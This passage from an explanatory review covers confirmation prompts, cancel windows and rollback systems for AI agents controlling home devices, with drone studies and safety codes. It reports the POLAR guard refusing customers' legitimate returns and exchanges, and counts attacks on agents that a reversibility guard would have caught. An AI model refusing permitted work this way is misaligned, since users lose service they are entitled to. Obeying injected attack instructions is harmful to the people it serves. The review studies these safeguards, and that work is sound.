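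The executive summary nevertheless states that the highest level of automation had "a greater number of catastrophic events". That is true only in comparison with the two middle groups. According to the report's discussion, the people working from the table, who fired every weapon by hand, did worst on this measure. Each group had three people, so one careless participant could have produced the whole pattern. The experiment supports a modest conclusion about workload and very little about cancel windows.

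The fourth group's high scores for knowing what was happening are also less impressive than they seem. Cummings and Mitchell say the scores came from questions put to the operators during the missions. But according to the 2005 report, the researchers dropped those questions because the answers disagreed with expert observers' ratings, and the report gives the same p-values for the ratings. One of the two things the observers rated under this heading was how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. The fourth group had a built-in advantage on that rating, because a drone that fires by itself can hardly be left waiting for an order to fire.

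The operators correctly called off an arming or firing action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight cases they removed the target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that operators understood the problem and were not just clicking on a box. For a designer, it suggests that people may prefer to correct the plan that led to an action rather than cancel the action itself. For example, an owner who learns that nobody will use the back room this week would rather take it off the heating schedule than cancel a countdown every night.

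### Automation bias, and what the drones can show about it

Both accounts of the experiment suggest *automation bias* as an explanation, meaning the tendency to go along with what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues noticed that people in the fourth group readily changed the drones' routes but seemed reluctant to interfere with arming and firing, which they appeared to regard as the computer's job. Automation bias is a plausible reason for letting a countdown run out, but it can't explain the errors of the people who fired by hand, since no computer was proposing anything to them. Mitchell and colleagues attributed those errors to heavy workload and a fixed routine of scanning the screen.

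The bias could affect either pattern, since people can go along with the computer by clicking "yes" at a prompt or by doing nothing during a cancel window. Clicking takes slightly more effort, so one might expect it to involve a little more thought, but Anthropic's testers show that this benefit can be small.

### Consent against exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two patterns more directly in 2002. One person controlled several simulated vehicles in a search for targets, either by hand, by approving the automation's actions (management by consent), or by stepping in to stop those actions (management by exception). According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), performance was clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative. Cummings and Mitchell report that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues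 found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell also criticise both studies for using a single level of automation for keeping the drone in the air, choosing its route, and managing its payload of weapons or cameras. The results therefore can't show whether asking for consent helped with the route, the payload or both. The same criticism would apply to a test of a household agent that asked about everything or about nothing.

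They found that "management-by-consent" performed worst, but this doesn't settle the matter because they use that term for their third group. In that group, the computer only suggested changes to the schedule, and users got into trouble by requesting too many delays. No user approved an action that the computer then carried out.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment with more participants and a clearer result. It analysed data from 41 people who each flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers, and the task was to label each one as a friend, an enemy or neither, and then to choose a road free of enemies for a convoy. Each person worked under four arrangements, in varying order. One was called "veto", but it was a form of undo, because the agent filed its label first and the person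 could change it afterwards.

| | Person labels | Agent suggests a label | Agent labels, person confirms | Agent labels and files, person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Accuracy, workload and stress were almost the same with confirmation and undo, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both did better than the first two arrangements. Suggestions alone saved no effort, because people still had to look at the picture and choose a label themselves.

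The arrangements differed more in how people dealt with the agents' mistakes. Every mission contained two targets that the drones had mislabelled and two that they had overlooked. People corrected fewer of the wrong labels under undo than under confirmation. They also found fewer of the overlooked targets under undo than under confirmation or when they did all the labelling themselves. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and mention automation bias. But they report no significance tests for these counts, and the wrong-road counts for confirmation and undo differ by only one person.

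The screen may have contributed too. Under confirmation, new targets stayed in a tab called "urgent" until the person dealt with them. Under undo, they went straight to a tab called "solved", which gave people little reason to look again. An app that lists a door unlocked by an agent under "Completed" would have the same problem, and changing the heading would be easy to test. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, who might have differed most between the two patterns.

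Confirmation did well here even though people had to confirm about two dozen labels in five minutes, a faster pace than most household agents would need. One reason may be that mistakes were common. About one label in twelve was wrong, and participants had been told to expect errors about one time in ten. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session and had no warning that it was coming. A good household agent would be more like Anthropic's test, because it would make fewer mistakes and its owner would get less practice at catching them.

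A wrong label also does no harm until someone relies on it. A participant who corrected one at the end of the mission, just before choosing the road, completely undid the mistake. The near tie between confirmation and undo therefore applies to records, and is weak evidence about physical actions such as opening a door.

### Ten seconds before a post

The drone studies tested cancel windows only in a simulator, but a group of privacy researchers tried one in people's everyday lives. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues changed Facebook in ways meant to keep people from publishing posts they would regret. They first tried three designs on 21 users for three weeks and interviewed 13 of them. In a later six-week field trial with 28 users, the team tested two changes. One reminded people who would be able to see a post, and the other held each post for about ten seconds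 and offered a button to cancel it.

The reminder did better, and could prevent unintended disclosures without being much of a burden. Participants were divided on the delay, describing it as both beneficial and annoying. Some people found the two designs helpful, while others thought them unnecessary or too intrusive.

A likely explanation is that the reminder gave people information, whereas the delay only gave them time. Ten seconds is enough to reread a post and regret its tone, but a writer who has forgotten that a manager is among the readers won't learn this from a countdown. The two changes could work well together.

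The annoyance also matters for physical devices. Gmail hides its delay, but the Facebook participants had to watch a timer even on posts they were happy with. A lock or heater also has to show its delay, so its users may react more like the Facebook participants than like Gmail users.

Twenty-eight volunteers are too few to measure an event as rare as a regretted post. They had also written the posts themselves and were looking at the screen when the timer started. The trial therefore shows how people feel about a short delay on their own actions, but not whether they would notice a delay on an action that an agent began while they were busy with something else.

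### How quickly people notice a fault

Whether a cancellation window is long enough depends partly on the display. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced drone operators to monitor five aircraft each for technical faults. At first, the operators compared numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking each aircraft took five minutes, and they found most faults late. The researchers then showed all five aircraft on one screen and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault. Checking each aircraft then took two minutes, and operators noticed a fault after five seconds on average. Adding five more aircraft didn't slow them down.

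A thirty-second cancel window would have been nearly useless with the first display but would have left 25 seconds to spare with the second. However, finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes with the first display and was no faster with the second, so an operator could see almost at once that something was wrong and still not know what to do about it.

An owner who sees "Unusual water flow" flashing with twenty seconds left on a countdown has to guess whether to cancel. It may be better to stop the countdown as soon as the owner opens the alert, at least where waiting is safe. The alert would then work as a confirmation prompt for owners who open it, and the action would still go ahead for those who don't.

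The same five operators used the displays in order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of a drop from minutes to seconds. The operators were also professionals whose only task was to watch a screen, and an owner at home will usually be slower.

### The comparison a household designer needs

Of these experiments, only Ruff's two studies compared approval with a veto. Both involved drones, and their results disagree. None of the experiments compared confirmation with a cancel window on a real lock, valve or heater in someone's home, and none followed people who were sometimes asleep or out. Anthropic's testers and the drone operators were all at their screens, so their experiments did not test the main difference between the two patterns, which is what happens when nobody answers.

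A useful trial would not need to be very large. Suppose people catch 13.6 per cent of wrong commands at a prompt, as Anthropic's testers did, and 30 per cent during a cancel window, the invented figure from the door example. If each household meets one planted mistake, the trial needs about 100 households for each pattern to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, compared with the three people per level in the drone experiment. If the window's true catch rate is only 20 per cent, the trial needs more than 500 households for each pattern.

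The trial would also have to be long. If one command in a hundred is wrong and the agent unlocks the door three times a day, a household would wait about a month on average for its first mistake. Researchers could save time by introducing mistakes more often, but then participants would learn to expect them, as Rebensky's participants did. The mistakes would also have to be safe. Researchers could use a cupboard lock instead of the front door, although people may pay less attention to a cupboard.

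Researchers would most need to record why someone failed to respond. If they logged only whether the action took place, they would count an unread message or a flat battery as agreement.

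## Software built to roll back the actions of agents and devices

When an owner catches a wrong command in time, software still has to reverse it. Since 2019, researchers have built prototypes for this, first for smart homes and then for AI agents. The prototypes differ mainly in where the reversing command comes from and what happens when there isn't one. Nearly all the tests took place on computers, so the results are better evidence about files and databases than about doors and valves.

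### Rolling back a household routine

Smart-home apps let people define *routines*, lists of commands that run together. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a routine that closes a window and then turns on the air conditioning. If the air conditioner fails, the house stays shut and gets hot, and if the window fails to close, the air conditioner runs with it open. The paper's program, SafeHome, runs on a home hub. It either completes every command in a routine or aborts the routine, reverses the commands it has already carried out, and tells the user.

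If this rule were applied strictly, one unresponsive lamp could stop the front door from locking, so users can tag each command as "must" or "best-effort". In a routine for leaving home, locking the door is a must and turning off the lights is best-effort. If the lights don't respond, the door still locks, and the user gets a message about the lights. If the lock doesn't respond, SafeHome aborts the routine and turns the lights back on.

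SafeHome reverses a command by returning the device to its earlier setting. Ahsan and colleagues accept that this can't physically undo a small fraction of commands, such as running the sprinklers for fifteen minutes or sounding a test alarm. SafeHome still resets the device in those cases, normally to "off", which leaves the lawn wet. The user can instead supply an "undo-handler", a substitute action for SafeHome to take. The fraction is small only if resetting a device counts as undoing the command, and resetting a heater doesn't remove the heat it has already released.

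Rolling back is also a physical action with its own risks. If the air conditioner fails after the window has closed, SafeHome reopens the window, although the owner may have left the house by then. The tags don't prevent this, because they record how much the user needs a command to succeed, not whether it is safe to reverse. Undoing the closing of a gas valve could be fatal, because it would let gas flow again.

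Two routines can also interfere with each other. Suppose one routine opens the garage every Monday at 11 p.m., sends a robotic bin out to the drive, and closes the garage again. If someone going to bed starts a "good night" routine at the same time, the garage door may come down on the bin. SafeHome prevents this by making each routine reserve all its devices before it starts, with rules for lending them to other routines in the meantime. Some databases let operations conflict and then roll some of them back. Ahsan and colleagues decided against this because they thought devices switching back and forth would disturb people in the house. They wanted rollback to happen only when a device fails.

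These guarantees add some delay. SafeHome's loosest setting requires only that the house end up in the same state as if the routines had run one after another. That setting was at most 23 per cent slower than running commands with no guarantee. In a demonstration with five routines, the strictest setting, which runs one routine at a time, took eight units of time, and the loosest took three.

In that demonstration, SafeHome ran on a small computer and controlled five real devices through commercial smart plugs. But a smart plug only switches power on and off, which is about the easiest command to reverse. The 23 per cent figure measures how quickly routines finish, not how well a rollback restores the house to its earlier state.

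### When the record of a device is wrong

A rollback depends on an accurate record of the earlier state. For each device, SafeHome keeps a list of the routines that have used it or are about to, along with the last setting left by a completed routine. If SafeHome aborts a routine but another has used the device since, it keeps the newer setting. This would solve the earlier problem of the partner who changed the thermostat, provided the change went through SafeHome. But SafeHome infers a device's current state from this list without querying the device, so it would presumably miss a dial that somebody turned by hand.

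Routines can also depend on each other's results. Suppose one routine turns on the porch light, and a second starts a camera because the light is on. If the first routine then aborts, the second has acted on a change that SafeHome has reversed. Transactuations, a 2019 system that also aims to keep a program's state consistent with the actual state of the house, cascades the abort, according to Ahsan and colleagues, so the second routine would have to roll back too. SafeHome instead makes the second routine wait until the first has finished. Waiting seems better for physical devices, since every extra rollback physically changes something in the house.

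Devices can also report a false state. Norris, Celik and colleagues (2020), in *IoTRepair*, distinguish devices that go silent from devices that keep working but send wrong readings. For example, if a thermostat briefly reports a temperature far above the real one, an app may open the windows to cool an empty house. None of the eight device platforms they examined detected such readings. When a device went silent, one of the platforms, SmartThings, returned the device's last known state or a default value. An owner who pressed "undo" might then see "Locked" because the door had been locked when the lock last reported.

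IoTRepair first cuts off the faulty device so its readings can't set off other devices. It then tries a list of remedies in order, such as repeating the command, restarting the device, or restoring an earlier recorded state. If they all fail, it prompts the user to repair the device by hand.

Norris and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into a simulated home with 17 devices and 11 apps, and found that IoTRepair reduced the number of incorrect device states by about 50 per cent on average. They assumed that a separate program had already identified each fault quickly and correctly. In a real house, noticing that a valve recorded as closed is actually open may be harder than correcting it. They give an unlocked door and an open valve as examples of what faults can cause, but the 50 per cent figure measures the reduction in incorrect device states, not in burglaries or floods.

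### Letting a model act first

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed GoEX, an early undo system for language-model agents. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that a result is often easier to judge than the code that produces it, so GoEX carries out the action and lets the user reverse it afterwards. They acknowledged that checking the process may be better in some cases, such as an audit report.

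For commands to online services, GoEX looks up the reversing command in a table. If the table has no entry, GoEX has the language model write a reversing command and records whether it worked. The model may therefore get each reversal wrong, but in principle only once. One failed reversal is tolerable for a message in a chat program but may be unacceptable for a gas valve. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to commands with a tested reversal.

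GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. The model can write a reversing operation, which GoEX tests on a small imitation of the database, or the database can hold the change open until the user accepts or rejects it. Holding the change open is more reliable but slower, and other users may have to wait. It is also closer to confirmation than to undo, because the change becomes permanent only if the user agrees, although the user sees the result before deciding.

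If an action can't be reversed, GoEX can only limit the damage, by restricting which accounts the model can use. A request to send a Slack message, for example, gives the model access to the user's Slack account but not to their bank account. Patil and colleagues implemented this crudely, by searching the request for the name of the service. They did not report how often the undo worked.

### Keeping a repair only if it helps

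Later systems have stricter rules about which actions an agent may take. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services without human help, and the danger is that a failed repair makes an outage worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give each state s of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and recalculates the score. It keeps the repair unless the score has risen, in which case it reverses the commands, starting with the last.

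In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that undo restores the recorded state exactly and that no other agent changes the system meanwhile, and it doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In the failed example, the severity doubled before the undo, so anyone using the service then had a worse outage. A heater would also do its damage before the undo.

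STRATUS rejects a command that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

In tests with three language models on two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to being able to try a repair, undo it, and try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists safety rules that allow rollback among recommended practices for agents, but says the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

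The STRATUS rule could be useful in a house because nobody has to notice the problem. An agent could open a valve, check a leak sensor after a few seconds, and close the valve again if the sensor is wet, even if the owner is asleep. However, the score can include only what sensors measure.

### Rewinding the agent together with its files

An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may draw false conclusions from it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and the files in its working folder before each of the agent's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier save point and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

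The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. The agent completed 62.2 per cent of them when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8 per cent with AgentRewind. The researchers also restarted each of 50 stuck runs both ways from the same point. AgentRewind rescued 30 per cent, and carrying on rescued 8 per cent.

The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built their benchmark around work in which ordinary tools often make changes they can't reverse, so AgentRewind had many chances to help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

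They also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewinds the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewinds both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Rewinds the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to physical devices. An agent whose memory was rewound while its files stayed changed did worse than one that was never rewound. In a house, only this kind of rewind is possible, because software can reset the agent's conversation but not the room.

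AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, including messages and commands to other services. If the agent sent such a command after the save point, its effect remains, and the agent may send the command again on its next attempt unless the note warns against it.

Yu, Yao and colleagues object in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to recognise its own failure. In their system, a separate language-model reviewer checks progress at intervals and can trigger a rollback. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods, again on computer-based tasks.

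Yu and colleagues also restrict what the agent may remember after a rollback. It can keep general lessons but not claims about the current state, because restoring the environment makes those claims false. In a house, many of them would stay true, such as that the agent has unlocked the door. The system also requires the agent to recheck any observation that depended on a reversed action, and a household agent would likewise need to recheck the lock.

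### Three conditions and five classes

Instead of reversing actions, a program can classify them in advance and decide which ones need a question. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent, or the person it acts for, can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

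An email fails the third condition as soon as it arrives. Unlocking a door also fails it if a visitor walks in before the agent relocks the door. As in planning, whether a thermostat passes the first condition depends on which facts the record has to cover. The conditions lead to five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside | Act |
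| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Another action can compensate at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without authorisation |

A tool with no record and no trusted description counts as R4, so the system asks before using it. A developer can lower a tool's class for a particular setting by recording a reason, unless the action discloses information.

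R3 also includes changes to physical state, so under the suggested policy an agent would have to ask before turning on a lamp, just as it would before starting a heater. In the earlier example, asking about the lamp cost more than 170 times as much as relying on undo. A household would need to use the exceptions freely, and would have to distinguish between devices itself because R3 doesn't.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools (62.1 per cent) in R0, most of which let an agent look things up. Another 31 were R1, 18 were R2, 39 were R3 and 115 (21.5 per cent) were R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half were irreversible (R4) and only about 15 per cent were exactly restorable (R1).

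These labels are weak evidence. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI, and only Sufi reviewed a sample. For most of the 148 rated tools, Sufi approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI. Even so, only 75 of the ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

Agreement was lowest for the R1 tools. Sufi reviewed all 31 and moved 30 of them to higher classes. Some of the disagreement arises because the definitions don't fully settle whether to count people who might notice a change. But reliable labels matter most in R1, where an agent may change something and tell the user later.

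The software also passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its rules correctly. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

### Finer classes, but no fewer questions

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether sorting actions by reversibility would spare people some prompts. They counted where their guard would have stopped to ask in 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times for a much simpler rule that asks before any action that changes something.

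The two counts were identical in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which made up most of the runs. Finer classes can reduce the number of questions only if many changes can be restored exactly, and few changes could be.

In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have stopped to ask about all 29 of those actions, while the simple rule would have asked about 18. The 11 extra cases all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the guard's total fell to 18.

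A third rule limited questions to the most serious actions. It needed just 1,087 questions but covered only 9 of the 29 attacks. These figures don't measure how people would have answered. If people approved as readily as Anthropic's testers did, most of the 29 attacks would have gone ahead anyway.

### Undo that erases somebody else's work

The study's most useful results come from small experiments on recovery. In one set, an agent edited a text file, another writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

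| Later change by someone else | Put back the whole old file | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Undo held back | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Undo held back | Undo held back |

Putting back the old file always restored the original text and deleted whatever anyone had added since. Under the planners' definition, an undo succeeds if it returns to the earlier state, so all of these undos succeeded.

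In Git, the program that software developers use to keep successive versions of their code, an undo meant for an agent's work removed a colleague's instead. The agent had saved a version and the colleague had then saved another on top of it, so going back one version removed the colleague's work from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. A household app that undid "the last change" could make the same mistake by cancelling a partner's thermostat setting instead of the agent's.

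Databases had a similar problem. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the other person's row.

In each case, a simple check prevented the loss. The software compared the current state with the one the agent had left, and reversed the action only if they matched. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of undo should measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether later work survives. SafeHome's list of routines provides some of this protection for devices.

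The researchers chose these cases to expose problems and tried only two or four variations of each, so the results show that such losses can happen, but not how often. The researchers also made the later changes one at a time, so they did not test what happens when someone turns a dial at the moment the undo arrives.

### Searching for the way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines classification with a search. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR uses hand-written relations to look for a sequence of commands that would reverse the change. An exact inverse scores close to 1. A compensation scores less, depending on what is lost, such as a cancellation fee. An action that permanently uses something up or affects the outside world scores 0.

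The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, ...)

If the steps score 1 and 0.855, the sequence scores 0.855 and passes the threshold of 0.80. Adding one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to 0. POLAR refuses the call if the score is too low or if it finds no complete sequence. It can ask the user instead, but Kang and colleagues have no verified results for that option.

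Tests of POLAR used six mostly small language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of these gains were at the airline and ranged from 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that scored highest without POLAR did worse with it in five of their six tests. In the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

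This may be because the actions POLAR most often blocked in the shop, according to the log of refusals, were returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. Refusing an action that is hard to reverse causes a failure when the user wants it done.

Another test casts doubt on the value of the search. The researchers removed every relation except exact inverses, which the airline rules don't contain, so this version of POLAR refused nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, a difference well within chance. Kang and colleagues accept that the results don't show that the search works better than a program that simply refuses. The score also measures whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

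POLAR never carried out the reversing sequences it found, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked. Kang and colleagues also warn that POLAR can approve a dangerous call if the person writing the rules leaves out an irreversible effect. In a house, such an effect could be a stranger coming in before the door is locked again.

### Few systems, and fewer tests on real devices

Systems that can undo actions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, about 6 per cent, offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery after a failure succeeded or what resources it required. AgentRewind's recovery figures came out two months after the survey.

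The 6 per cent figure is rough, because the researchers did not try to find every relevant work. If anything, it may be too high for the field as a whole, since they searched specifically for work on rollback, deletion and similar controls.

Ding and colleagues also discuss robots, and write that "physical state has no undo". They suggest requiring an agent to check its beliefs before an irreversible movement and to keep a record that can be used to explain a mistake afterwards. No robot benchmark in the survey tests for either.

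Of the systems described here, SafeHome has come closest to a physical trial, with its smart plugs. STRATUS, AgentRewind and POLAR worked only on simulated or digital tasks. A trial of undo in a home would need to check the state of the room or the lawn as well as the switch.

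## Safety codes and product rules for delayed and remote physical action

Researchers have hardly tried undo on real doors and valves, but engineers have for decades been writing safety rules for machines that start with nobody at the controls. Several of these rules include a countdown. They seldom include the source of a figure such as five seconds, so they are better evidence of engineers' judgement than of how people behave. They also list what else a machine must have before its designers may rely on a countdown, and that list is usually longer than the rule about the delay.

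### Five seconds before a garage door closes

A garage door opener can close the door on a timer or on a command from a phone while nobody is watching. UL 325, the American safety standard for door openers, has allowed this since 2009, according to the manufacturers' association DASMA. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has its own mandatory rule for openers in homes, *16 CFR Part 1211*. A proposal to add a section on unattended operation to it appeared in the Federal Register (2015).

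Under the federal rule, someone must first deliberately enable unattended closing, for example with a switch on the motor unit. When a command to close arrives, an alarm must sound and a light must flash in the garage for at least five seconds before the door moves. If anyone presses an ordinary door control during that time, such as the wall button or a handheld remote, the opener must cancel the unattended closing, though the press may still move the door as it normally would. Pressing one of these controls while the door is closing stops the door.

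Unlike the cancel windows described so far, this one serves whoever is in the garage. The alarm has to be audible there, but the section on unattended operation doesn't require any notice to the person who sent the command. If an agent closes the door at night, the alarm can warn a teenager fetching a bicycle even if the owner is asleep.

That helps explain why five seconds can be enough here when two minutes may be too short for an owner with a phone. The teenager is already on the spot and doesn't have to work out what the agent intended. Even if the teenager doesn't find the button, stepping back from the doorway is enough.

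The alarm can still fail to warn someone. It only has to reach 45 decibels at ten feet, quieter than normal conversation, so a driver with the radio on could miss it. The flashing light may help the driver, but a toddler might not understand either signal, and neither signal protects a parked car.

### What stops the door if nobody reacts

The rule therefore requires obstruction sensing as well as the alarm. The opener must begin to reverse the door within two seconds of the door touching an obstruction, and then open it fully. Testers check this over 50 cycles with a one-inch-high object on the floor and any force adjustment at its most severe setting. The door can still bruise somebody by pressing on them before it reverses.

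An unattended door also needs a second form of protection, often a beam of light across the doorway that reverses the door before it touches anything. One alternative is a pressure-sensitive strip on the door's edge that responds to a force of 15 pounds or less. Each of the two systems can detect some obstructions that the other misses. For example, a beam close to the floor could pass under the back of a car, and the opener would then have to detect the contact.

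Every time the door closes, the opener must check that the second device is present and working. If a wire has broken, a closing door must reopen, and an open one may come down no more than a foot. Contact detection must keep working despite any fault in the low-voltage external wiring. An agent's software could copy this arrangement by testing the leak sensor before opening a valve and leaving the valve closed if the sensor doesn't respond.

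The rule also limits retries. If an obstruction sensor reverses an unattended door, the opener may try once more. If that also fails, it must suspend unattended closing until somebody uses the wall button, a remote or a keypad. An agent told to make sure the garage is shut might repeat any command that fails. The limit would stop it from continuing to close the door on an obstruction that may be a person.

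Separate controllers, which let a phone operate an older opener, have to follow similar rules. If the alarm is a separate unit, the controller must confirm that the alarm works before moving the door. If the controller can't tell which way the door will go next, it must sound the alarm before any movement. It must also not interfere with the opener's own protection. DASMA (2020) warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified. If an agent used an uncertified controller, the door might close without warning, although a compliant opener would still reverse it on contact.

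### Keeping a finger on the button

The federal rule also provides for *hold-to-run* control, in which the action continues only while a person keeps pressing a button. The button must be within sight of the door. If the person lets go before the door reaches the floor, the door must reverse and open completely. Any handheld remote supplied with such an opener may open the door but not close it.

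Hold-to-run is therefore safer than ordinary confirmation when the person stops giving input. After someone taps "yes", the machine carries on even if they walk away. With hold-to-run, the door reopens if the person lets go, whether because they fainted, got distracted or saw a cat in the doorway.

Openers can also use hold-to-run as a fallback. If the beam has failed, the rule lets the opener close the door while somebody who can see it holds the button. The opener can no longer detect an obstruction itself, so a person has to watch for one throughout the movement. Similarly, an agent whose camera had failed could require somebody in the room to operate the heater, instead of sending the usual prompt to a phone.

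A "press and hold" button in an app doesn't provide the same protection, because the person may be in another city. Also, if the phone sends one message when the finger goes down and another when it lifts, losing the second leaves the machine running. A safer app would send a signal several times a second while the button is held, and the machine would stop as soon as the signals stopped.

Hold-to-run suits actions that last a few seconds. Nobody will hold a button all night to keep a room warm.

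### Time to leave before the gas arrives

Some fire-suppression systems flood a room with gas to protect things that water would ruin, such as computers. The National Fire Protection Association has one standard for carbon dioxide systems, NFPA 12, and another, NFPA 2001, for "clean agents", gases that put out fires without leaving a residue. Carbon dioxide at the concentrations used can kill people in the room. Nobody can undo the release, so the warning has to come before it.

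US workplace rules, reproduced by FindLaw, require an alarm before a dangerous discharge from a fire-extinguishing system, with enough time for employees to get out. For carbon dioxide, the rule applies at concentrations of 4 per cent or more, according to J. J. Keller's *Fixed extinguishing systems, gaseous agent*. The delay before discharge depends on the room. The insurer AXA XL considers 20 to 30 seconds adequate in many cases, while a US military building specification published by WBDG requires enough time for evacuation under the worst conditions.

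With clean agents, a small change in concentration can make a large difference to how long people have. NFPA tabulates the longest permitted exposures to a gas called HFC-227ea:

| Concentration | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 5 minutes |
| 11.0% | 68 seconds |
| 11.5% | 36 seconds |
| 12.0% | 29 seconds |

A person who needs a minute to leave would be within the limit at 11 per cent but not at 11.5 per cent. The designer compares how fast the person can escape with how fast the harm occurs. The test for undo is similar, except that the person stops the danger instead of escaping it.

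NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026), in effect since May, requires a study of how long people take to leave. Concentrations that allow less than five minutes' exposure remain forbidden in normally occupied spaces unless such a study, based on the shorter time, wins approval. Timing people in a practice evacuation is an acceptable method. (The explanatory notes swap the usual abbreviations for the time people have and the time they need, which could confuse an engineer, but the comparison itself is the right way round.)

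The designer of a household system could measure this similarly by sending harmless test alerts at different hours and recording how long the owner takes to respond. The slow responses would matter most, as they do when estimating the downsides of undo.

### A timer that the gas drives itself

The rules for carbon dioxide systems strictly limit what can operate the countdown. Control panels used to run the delay and the alarm electronically. According to AXA XL's *Guidance for Carbon Dioxide Time Delays* (2020), some systems discharged without going through the panel, so no delay ran, no alarm sounded, and the people inside were exposed to a potentially fatal concentration of gas.

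Since 2005, NFPA 12 has required pneumatic delays and alarms on every carbon dioxide system that could endanger people. Gas pressure operates them, so the gas can't reach the room without setting them off. Designers may add electronic versions but can't use them as substitutes. Owners of existing systems had until the end of 2008 to comply.

The same weakness could easily exist in a home. Suppose an agent's app holds every "start heater" command for two minutes. Commands that bypass the app skip this countdown, so the heater would come on at once if an old schedule started it or an attacker sent the command straight to the device. A countdown inside the heater would delay these commands too, as well as any the agent sent by mistake.

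NFPA 12 doesn't permit new systems that flood a normally occupied space with carbon dioxide, even if they have a pneumatic delay, though existing ones may stay. The committee evidently did not want to rely on everyone always getting out in time.

### Where waiting would be worse

A delay can also make a fire more dangerous. In a paint-spraying booth, for instance, the fire could spread too far before the gas arrived. Revisions for the 2025 edition of NFPA 2001 let designers omit the delay where it would increase the threat to life and property (NFPA, 2024). In its explanation, the committee mentions both fast-growing fires and damage to equipment and processes.

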